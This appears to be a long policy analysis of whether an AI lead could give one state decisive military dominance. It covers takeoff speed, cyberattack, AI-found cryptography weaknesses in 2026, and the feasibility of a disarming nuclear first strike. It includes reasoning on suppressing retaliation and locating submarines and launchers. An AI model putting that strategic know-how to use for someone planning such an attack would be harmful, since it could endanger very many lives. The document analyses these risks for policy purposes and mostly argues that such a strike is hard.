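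In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post from the researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A project with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold increase in productivity for the same effect, and a government could start with far more money.

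In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead could be decisive without a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a country thirty years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered them, since the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

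A few months later he found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further from each other as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which also speed up its rivals, the lead in time shrinks. A year's worth of secret ideas, for example, is only about five weeks' worth once everybody innovates ten times as fast. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that gradual, widely shared progress works against a decisive lead. He still thought one company could probably gain such a lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

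The dispute therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own and whether it can keep that part secret. Automation could help with secrecy, because human researchers publish papers, talk to friends and change jobs, while AI researchers in a closed data centre need not. But if AIs do the research, a thief who copies the leader's model gets its whole research staff. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that security experts at major AI companies had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated those companies already. This report is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and an intruder with access to a company's network does not necessarily have its best model. Still, a leader that plans for a six-month gap should probably also plan for a one-month gap.

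### What released models can show

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the best open-weight model were three months behind the best closed one and AI progress sped up tenfold, that three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace.

Such a comparison does not directly measure the gap between the United States and China, because a Chinese company can also keep its best model closed. It leaves out unreleased models too. If the public gap is three months, but the leader holds its best model back for six months and the laggard publishes at once, the real gap is nine months. If the laggard instead holds its models back for nine months, there may be no real gap. Public benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases or show how much a private model is speeding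 up its owner's research.

AI already helps with AI research. Ord mentions a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, which researchers found with AI in 2022, and more recent uses of AI to write code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. Rendall and colleagues go a little further, suggesting that the early stages of the feedback loop are arguably visible, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering.

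None of these examples shows how much faster research goes, but Thorstad's point about bottlenecks gives a rough ceiling. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have run without cheap AI labour, so the true effect could be larger. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. Outsiders would then know how long each cycle of the loop takes, but not whether r is above or below the threshold.

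### Why chips still matter

AI has improved through both more computing and better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the computing used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance roughly threefold a year. A laggard with fewer chips can train a strong model if it learns the right methods, which makes theft more rewarding. But a leader who keeps the methods secret has an advantage that nobody can estimate by counting its chips.

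A developer with more chips can run more AI researchers at the same time. Davidson and colleagues expect whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms to go through a software explosion fastest. A thief can quickly copy a model but cannot copy the data centres. If a laggard stole the leader's model but had a tenth as many chips, its research would go at about a quarter of the leader's pace, with λ at 0.6 as in the earlier example (0.1 to the power 0.6 is about 0.25). Kokotajlo's two cars are identical, so the time between them never changes. Here the leader would be about four times as fast, so its lead would grow in months as well as in ideas, even after a perfect theft. Rules on chip exports are partly meant to preserve that difference in chips.

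A shortage of chips can also stop the leader. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold gain. The leader would then have to wait many months for better chips and years for new factories, while the laggard could still make the software improvements the leader had already made. The leader's advantage would be greatest when its progress stalled, and would then shrink as the laggard approached the same limit.

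## How would an AI lead become military power?

An AI lead consists of models, chips and research results. To overpower another state, the leader has to turn them into something else, such as a better weapon, a successful attack on the other side's computers, or an economy that can outproduce it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND, the analyst Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI (AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans) have said it could give a state:

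- military and cyber power that other states cannot defend themselves against
- defences that make the state invulnerable, even to a large nuclear attack
- economic growth explosive enough to shift the international balance of power
- tools for controlling information that can manipulate an opponent's political system

Mueller reports these claims without endorsing them. Invulnerability to nuclear attack matters mainly in a contest between nuclear powers, but the leader could use the other capabilities against anyone.

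### Wonder weapons and subnuclear dominance

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND use the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that emerges suddenly and gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gives the example of an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that the enemy could not retaliate in kind. It also describes a slower change, in which AGI alters what makes armed forces strong. For example, finding things might become easier than hiding them, or many cheap weapons might start to beat a few precise ones. The states that adapted best would gain the most, whoever had made the breakthrough.

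*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the possible advantages into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still work against it. The paper's examples of what might give a state this dominance include next-generation drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have upset the nuclear balance too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. The paper suggests this could come from sensors that reveal submarines, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

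Subnuclear dominance is not enough for a singleton, because any state with a working nuclear arsenal could still threaten the leader's supremacy. The boundary between the tiers depends partly on who is attacked. A cyberweapon that shut down a nuclear-armed country's power stations and hospitals would leave its missiles usable, and the government might well fire them in response. The leader might therefore dare to use such a weapon fully only against countries without nuclear weapons.

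### From a discovery to a working force

The most general route is faster research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, rather than as one new weapon. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of undersea sensing. If AI made progress in that field ten times as fast by 2030, scientists would have made a century of ordinary progress by 2040. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, the science would be fifty years past the level that planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

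This is an illustration, not a forecast, and experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. The OpenAI paper contrasts the Microsoft chief executive's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They say AI could even slow science down if it made good predictions from wrong theories and so led researchers to keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues thought the case for a substantial speed-up was getting stronger, but found very few measurements of one.

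Even a very large speed-up in research would not produce an equally fast change in armies. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines that interwar Germany gains a century of technology and has stealth bombers and F-35-level fighters by 1938. Besides a complete set of blueprints, Germany would have needed the alloys, the microchips, the machines that make both, and pilots and mechanics trained on planes that nobody had ever flown.

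In his chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even if an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, people would still have to set up the factories and make a thousand small decisions about production. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more before they could use the swarms in battle. The people involved would disagree about what they wanted, and many would know things that the planners did not. Fearon points out that some of these difficulties do not come from a lack of intelligence. For example, mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can guarantee that people will reveal their true preferences in every group decision.

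Testing is also slow, because an AI can simulate a future war but there are no data from that war to check the simulation against. This makes it hard to tell whether a new simulation is more accurate than the old one or more misleading.

Automation could weaken Fearon's argument. If machines run the factories and supply depots, as Gubrud imagined in 1997, the leader has fewer people to retrain and persuade. But existing factories and their managers have to produce the first generation of those machines. Automation would probably take several years to remove the human delays, which might be longer than the leader has.

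How long the leader would have a new weapon to itself depends on two gaps:

F = g + (b₂ − b₁)

Here F is the time between the leader fielding the weapon and the laggard fielding it. The gap in discovery, g, is how much earlier the leader has the idea. The leader takes b₁ to turn the idea into a working force, and the laggard takes b₂. If the leader has the idea six months earlier and both need eight years to build, the leader has the weapon to itself for six months. If the leader needs five years and the laggard eight, the leader has it to itself for three and a half years. If the laggard needs five years and the leader eight, the laggard fields the weapon two and a half years before the leader. These figures are invented, but when building takes years, a small difference in building speed can outweigh a lead of a few months in AI.

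This is why many defence analysts care more about adoption than invention. Mitre told the Senate that the history of military innovation supports this view. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues suspect that AI may be where electricity was when factories used it only to replace their central source of mechanical power. According to Mueller, China's leaders might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to make better use of it.

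Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring "compute mobilization latency," the time from a government's decision to use a country's computing power for national purposes until that power is available. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival might have fewer at its disposal in the first week of a crisis if its chips are scattered among private companies.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because the weapon is software. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. These programmers would need chips and electricity but no new factories or training grounds, and they could start the same day.

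Mitre calls the extreme case a "splendid first cyber strike", after the Cold War phrase for a perfect nuclear first strike. The victim could not launch a cyberattack in return, but it could still retaliate with its missiles, aircraft and troops. To gain a larger advantage, the attacker would have to disrupt the networks that the victim's armed forces use to find targets and pass on orders, and then attack while those networks were down. Fearon accepts that if only one state could do this, and could also find every intruder in its own systems, it could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least in the short run. He does not know whether such an ability is realistic.

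If both sides can break into each other's systems, commanders would not know whether an enemy had already compromised their equipment, or whether a failure was sabotage or an ordinary fault. Fearon thinks this would make any complicated operation riskier to start and could be a mild force for peace.

Companies and governments took the threat more seriously in 2026. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks may be months away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later OpenAI announced that its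 Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

These warnings are good evidence that AI makes serious attacks cheaper and available to more people. They are much weaker evidence that one state could carry out a splendid first cyber strike, which would require disabling nearly everything at once. As hacking skill spreads, a monopoly becomes less likely, and the defender can use similar models to find and repair its own weaknesses. The attacker's best chance is before those repairs are made, which may take a long time in a hospital or on a warship.

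### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026 a few companies had a capability roughly like the one Mitre had described. The first signs became public in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers working with one of the company's models had weakened a newly designed digital signature scheme and found a better attack on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

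The later findings did affect systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

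In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) noted in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA had disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

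The government first responded publicly on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that this newer encryption does not share the weaknesses. The two companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but have moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

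The case shows that a strategically important capability can appear inside a data centre without a factory, a test range or anything else that a satellite could photograph. Very few people know what the capability is. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that officials had not named the affected algorithms and that, as far as he understands, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. A rival government would have struggled to judge how far ahead the Americans were.

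But the findings also show how hard it is to keep such a capability exclusive. Two companies made discoveries separately, and a third was making progress. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a Chinese laboratory could find them without stealing anything. American systems were vulnerable too, and when the US government warned the operators of its own networks to change their encryption, it also alerted its rivals and gave up part of whatever advantage it had. A government that wanted to exploit such a weakness for longer would have to keep it secret, leaving its own citizens and allies exposed.

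The advantage might last longer for old messages than for new ones. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), and new encryption cannot protect messages that have already been copied. A state that could read years of an opponent's old traffic might learn about the opponent's plans, agents and weapons' weak points. That would help greatly in a war, but the state would still need forces able to act on what it learned.

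### Outproducing an opponent

The third route is economic. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's power may come to depend less on its population than on how many advanced chips it has and how capable its AI is. Pruet and colleagues cite a model from the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest to date.

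Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One doubles its output every year while the other grows by 5% a year. After five years, the first economy is 25 times the size of the second. If it spends 2% of its output on its armed forces, its military budget equals half of the other country's economy. Nobody has seen growth like this, but if it happened, the leader could win with enormous numbers of ordinary weapons, without needing a decisive new weapon.

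This route also faces the most physical limits. Better software can run on existing chips, but more drones need more motors, batteries, explosives and power stations. Opponents would see the new factories and could build their own, look for allies or attack before the leader had finished.

Fearon thinks the most important military effects of AGI may nevertheless come through the defence industry. The state that gains most may be the one that makes its defence industry radically more efficient, which in his view depends more on how well its society and government work than on the quality of its AI. Procurement reform creates losers, who can still oppose it through elections and the courts even if the state has better AI.

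### Manipulating an opponent's politics

The last route would defeat a country without defeating its army. Zweibelson calls it "phantasmal war", an attack on a society's shared sense of reality. An AGI might flood social media with convincing fakes while disrupting financial markets and infrastructure through untraceable cyberattacks. People would no longer be able to tell what was true, and soldiers would never leave their barracks because the AI had destroyed the social order that motivates them to serve. Zweibelson says that today's AI cannot do this and offers the idea as theory. He gives no way to test how much confusion it would take to stop an army from fighting.

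Fearon thinks AGI is more likely to confuse people than to control them. He considers it fanciful that an AGI could quickly bring a large majority to believe whatever its owner wanted, though there would be little defence if it could. Social media has so far produced many competing stories and general distrust, and he expects AGI to produce more of both. A distrustful public is as hard for a foreign government to lead as for its own.

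Division could still help an attacker, because a government that cannot pass a budget or call up reserves is easier to invade. But influence campaigns can work against either side, and both states and small groups can run them. The same tools might weaken the public cooperation that the leader needs to build factories and reform its armed forces.

### Does better targeting help the attacker?

Conquest usually means taking territory, and Fearon expects AI to make that harder once more than one state has it. Attackers expose themselves when they cross territory, so if AI improves surveillance and makes weapons more accurate, defenders can find and hit them more easily. Attackers can use the same technology to suppress the defender's fire, but Fearon sees no reason why it should help them more than it helps the defender. Mines remotely controlled by the defender would add to the difficulty.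 Fearon offers this as a guess, and the use of drones to stop Russian advances in Ukraine supports it.

The argument assumes that both sides have the technology, but in a bid for world domination, only one side might have it. If the leader can see every vehicle and the defender can see almost nothing, the leader can destroy the defender's guns first and then advance. Fearon himself mentions that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize some territory. He also worries that better targeting would help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

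Fearon proposes that the defender put its conventional missiles on submarines, bombers and trucks that move around, so that finding them all becomes an extremely difficult computing problem. Deploying missiles this way takes time, and a country that started only after its rival had the new targeting system might be too late. The advantage of the defence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will make conquest easy in the long run, but a weaker reason to doubt it in the first year or two.

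### What could each route do to a state without nuclear weapons?

Subnuclear dominance most threatens states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The times below are rough judgements, counted from when the leader has the necessary AI.

| Route | Time to take effect | What holds it back | Likely effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Days to months | Access to the target's systems, and repairs | Blind forces and failing infrastructure, perhaps only for a while |
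| Political manipulation | Months to years | Public distrust of every source, including the attacker | Division and delay, more than obedience |
| Faster weapons research | Years | Testing, production and training | Defeat by weapons that it cannot match |
| Mass production and growth | Years to decades | Factories, energy and materials | Defeat by numbers, or dependence on the leader's economy |

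Cyberattack looks like the fastest way to turn an AI lead into military power, and it would be most dangerous alongside forces the leader already has. The United States and China can each defeat most countries without AGI. If one of them could also shut down a small neighbour's communications and air defences for a week, it might win before the neighbour repaired them. A small country with a leading AI company and a weak army would gain much less from the same software, because it could not follow the attack with an invasion.

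To govern a country after winning the battle, an occupier would need people or machines to police the streets, run the ministries and deal with resistance, and no army has yet shown that AI can do this work. The side with the AI lead might prefer threats to occupation. If it can repeatedly switch off a country's electricity, it may be able to get trade terms, military bases or a change of government without sending in troops.

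## Could the leader disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

Cyberattacks, better conventional weapons and a larger economy all leave the threat of nuclear retaliation in place. Removing that threat is the hardest of the six links because a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time anyone tries it, whereas a leader can recover from a failed weapons programme or a lost battle.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House, told 80,000 Hours that the leader could take away a rival's second-strike capability by destroying its weapons, disabling the command system that would order their use, or shooting down whatever the rival fires back. Against Russia or China, the leader would probably need to combine all three.

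### Six requirements

In June 2026 Pimpale argued that AI could make such an attack possible. An attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time:

| Requirement | Why it has been hard | What Pimpale expects an AI lead to change |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Many nuclear states plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack | Faster-arriving missiles, and cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
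| Find and destroy submarines | They hide in the open ocean, and each can carry hundreds of warheads | Large satellite constellations and underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They disperse in a crisis and keep moving | The same satellites, with AI to analyse the images |
| Destroy every silo | It takes almost a direct hit, and silos have the fastest reaction time | More accurate missiles |
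| Intercept surviving missiles | An interceptor costs more than a missile | Much cheaper interceptors, many of them in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout would kill tens of millions of people | Accurate, low-yield warheads that kill far fewer |

Pimpale thinks that none of these requirements is physically impossible to meet, and that they have protected deterrence because meeting them all costs too much. The scenario in Pimpale's longer study is set between 2032 and 2038 and does not require superintelligence. Its AI does nearly all routine office work and most programming, and helps human engineers design satellites and missiles. AI agents were already close to that level in programming by late 2026, so construction may be the slow part. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt the strike, since Russia has no significant AI industry.

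The attack looks easiest in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, and most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol, so the attacker knows where nearly everything is except a few submarines. The rival's level of alert therefore matters as much as the leader's technology. If a nervous government sends out more submarines and launchers, the attack becomes much harder than the leader planned for.

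Suppressing launch on warning also depends on how the rival behaves. Pimpale estimates that some missiles could arrive in under ten minutes, while a government would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. In the KBIA radio interview *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist said that some nuclear wars may be winnable, but only against "an adversary that is willing to let you win". His example was a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and waits too long. An attacker can try to encourage that mistake but cannot count on it.

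### When interceptors cost less than missiles

The economic argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to cancel a weapon with what the other side spends to add it:

C = cost of cancelling one weapon ÷ cost of adding one weapon

In Pimpale's example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. C, the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost, is 10, so the defender has to spend far more than the attacker. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard still pays $1 million for a missile, C falls to 0.1. The laggard can then no longer overcome the leader's defences by building more missiles, because the leader can stop each one for a tenth of what it cost.

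For this to happen, interceptors have to become a hundred times cheaper. But the same article forecasts only that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show where the savings might come from. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending and administration and sales 21–22%, and most of this is desk work. Making and launching the products takes the other 31–51%. If AI did all the desk work for free and everything else stayed the same, rockets would become only two or three times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, factory work and purchased parts would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper, because much of their price covers research and testing.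 A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

The ratio also depends on how many interceptors each missile requires. Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine cheap decoys, and the defence cannot tell them apart. Firing one $100,000 interceptor at each object would cost $1 million, which brings C back to 1. Current American interceptors hit about 55% of the time, according to Pimpale. If the leader's new interceptors were no better and the leader fired four at each object, C would rise to 4.

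Interceptors in orbit can avoid the decoys by hitting a rocket while it is still climbing, but at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and deterrence, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale envisages about 100,000, which could stop roughly 60 such missiles launched together from one area if the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles. At $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. Winter-Levy mentioned American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's.

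Stopping 60 missiles would do little against a full Russian attack, but it might be enough against what was left of an arsenal the leader had just struck. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence the part that makes the scheme viable.

### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose the rival has 400 nuclear weapons at separate locations, and the leader destroys each one independently with probability r. The chance that none survives is

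P = r⁴⁰⁰

If the leader destroys each weapon with 99% reliability, its chance of destroying them all is about 2%, and on average four weapons survive. A 90% chance of destroying them all requires about 99.97% reliability per weapon, or one failure in roughly 3,800 attempts. To be 95% confident of a failure rate that low, the leader would have to run more than 11,000 realistic trials without a failure.

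Missile defence makes the task easier. If the leader also intercepts each surviving weapon with probability q, a weapon gets through only when both the strike and the defence fail:

P = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)]⁴⁰⁰

If the strike is 99% reliable, intercepting 90% of the surviving weapons raises the chance that nothing gets through from 2% to 67%. To reach 90%, the leader would have to intercept about 97.4% of them. The strike still has to be very reliable, because at 95% reliability and 90% interception the chance is only 13%.

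These calculations assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but this is often untrue. If a submarine sinks, all its warheads are lost, and most of an arsenal may depend on one command system. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of disabling that system for long enough to find and attack every weapon, and that it then destroys each one with 99.99% reliability. If it fails to disable the system, its reliability drops to 95%. The average reliability is still about 99%, but the chance that no weapon survives is about 77%, instead of 2% if survival were independent. This is because nearly all the misses happen in the 20% of cases where the leader fails to disable the system, and about 20 weapons survive in those cases.

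A single error that affects many strikes at once can also ruin an attack. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of total success if the leader's map of targets is right, but there is a 30% chance that decoys have made the map wrong. The overall chance of success falls to 63%. Sending more warheads would not fix this error, since they would go to the same wrong places.

Disabling the command system might not stop retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear launch. The commander opens it if the country appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", to arrange retaliation after its leaders had died. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike, according to the Modern War Institute.

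The leader's best hope is therefore a single point of failure in the rival's forces. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) identifies a possible one in the United States, where, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Assassinating the president might delay retaliation until a successor took over. A government that feared this could give more people the authority to launch, but that would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

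### Submarines, launchers and silos

Winter-Levy described submarines as generally the safest part of an arsenal. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to find submarines by sound, and the ocean is getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a leader that missed just one could still lose the war.

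AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale expects satellites to pick up the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and lasers to detect submarines near the surface in clear weather, even stationary ones. But a satellite would lose track of a submarine after finding it. Pimpale thinks only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously, and they still have trouble operating on their own. Winter-Levy adds that most of these drones have little endurance, that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and that some would have to work in waters where the other side could destroy them. A submarine's owner can also create false contacts by playing recordings of it through underwater loudspeakers.

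From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks the tracking never came close to making a disarming strike possible, but it shows that a submarine force can be vulnerable for years if its owner is slow to adapt. Winter-Levy also cited the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

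Mobile launchers may be an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI can learn to recognize launchers from photographs of parades in Beijing, and it could greatly reduce the area the attacker has to search and bomb. But the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentioned netting over roads, dummy vehicles, and moving at night or under cloud. A rival in a crisis could also attack the satellites. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that drones that watch launchers constantly might overcome some of these tricks. However, the drones would have to survive deep inside the rival's territory.

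The leader already knows where its rival's silos are, so destroying them depends on accuracy. Pimpale cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found in 2017 that modern missiles are far more precise than those of the Cold War. Future missiles might land within metres of their targets, so an attacker could use much smaller warheads with little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll would make a government less reluctant to attack. Greater accuracy would also help it destroy silos, but not submarines it has not found.

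### Why more data may not be enough

Finding hidden weapons depends on combining many kinds of information into one reliable picture, which engineers call sensor fusion. Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that no computer can reliably do this well enough for a disarming strike. Officers have promised such a capability before, as in 1996, when the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface.

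*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons. One is that data can be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what is true, and that theory can't come from the reports themselves. Geist told KBIA that a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge you don't have.

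Geist's other reason comes from the theory of computation. If there are 30 sonar contacts and each could be a submarine or a decoy, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion. Each extra contact doubles that number, so a computer a thousand times faster could check every combination for only ten more contacts in the same time. Good software can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but no known method is always fast for the hardest problems of this type.

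Lin admires the book but notes two limits to its argument. It applies to the worst possible cases, and real battlefields may usually be easier. Computers can also often find a nearly right answer quickly when they can't find the exact one. Both limits suggest AI will be useful in ordinary war, where a commander who finds 95% of the enemy's tanks will probably win. They matter less for a disarming strike, because the opponent has every reason to create the worst case on purpose and a nearly right answer may miss a submarine. Still, Geist's argument does not prove that every arsenal is safe, since a complacent rival might leave the leader an easy problem.

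Lin points out that the rival also knows its own submarines and launchers better than the attacker does, so it can simulate attacks on them to see which deceptions work. AI helps with deception too. The Modern War Institute describes fake images inserted into satellite feeds and fleets of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's behaviour. Geist thinks AI may be more useful for this kind of deception than for seeing through it.

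### An operation nobody can rehearse

James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligent planner could not give a government high confidence in a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but its operators see it run every day and can fix what goes wrong. Cyberattacks are hard to rehearse too. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker cannot test its malware on the rival's real command network, since the test could look like the start of a war. The attacker has to practise on a model of a network that the rival keeps secret.

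Fearon adds that no intelligence can predict some things, such as a submarine route that a commander picks by tossing a coin in a closed room. Rivals can also air-gap their nuclear systems (cut them off from outside networks) and confirm orders with printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib similarly point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and that modern ones can work with electronics a 1950s engineer would recognise. They are more cautious than Fearon, though, and think AI might still find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders.

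A near-perfect missile defence would lead rivals to look for other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon suggests that states could also hide weapons in advance on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the leader's own country. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, states could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where no enemy navy could follow. Goldstein and Salib mention that a more desperate state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Interceptors couldn't prevent this, but carrying out the threat would also kill the state's own people, so the leader might not believe it.

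Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a successful first strike if the rival's forces stay as they are. He allows one exception to his argument, an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders or the people in its chain of command, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case.

### Would 95% be enough?

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the podcast's summary of the interview, concludes that an attack would be a huge gamble even if the leader were confident of destroying 95% of an arsenal, because the remaining 5% of Russian or Chinese weapons could do vast damage to the United States. In an arsenal of 400 weapons, 5% is 20. Leaders also have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like and a much vaguer one of what they would gain by winning an AI race.

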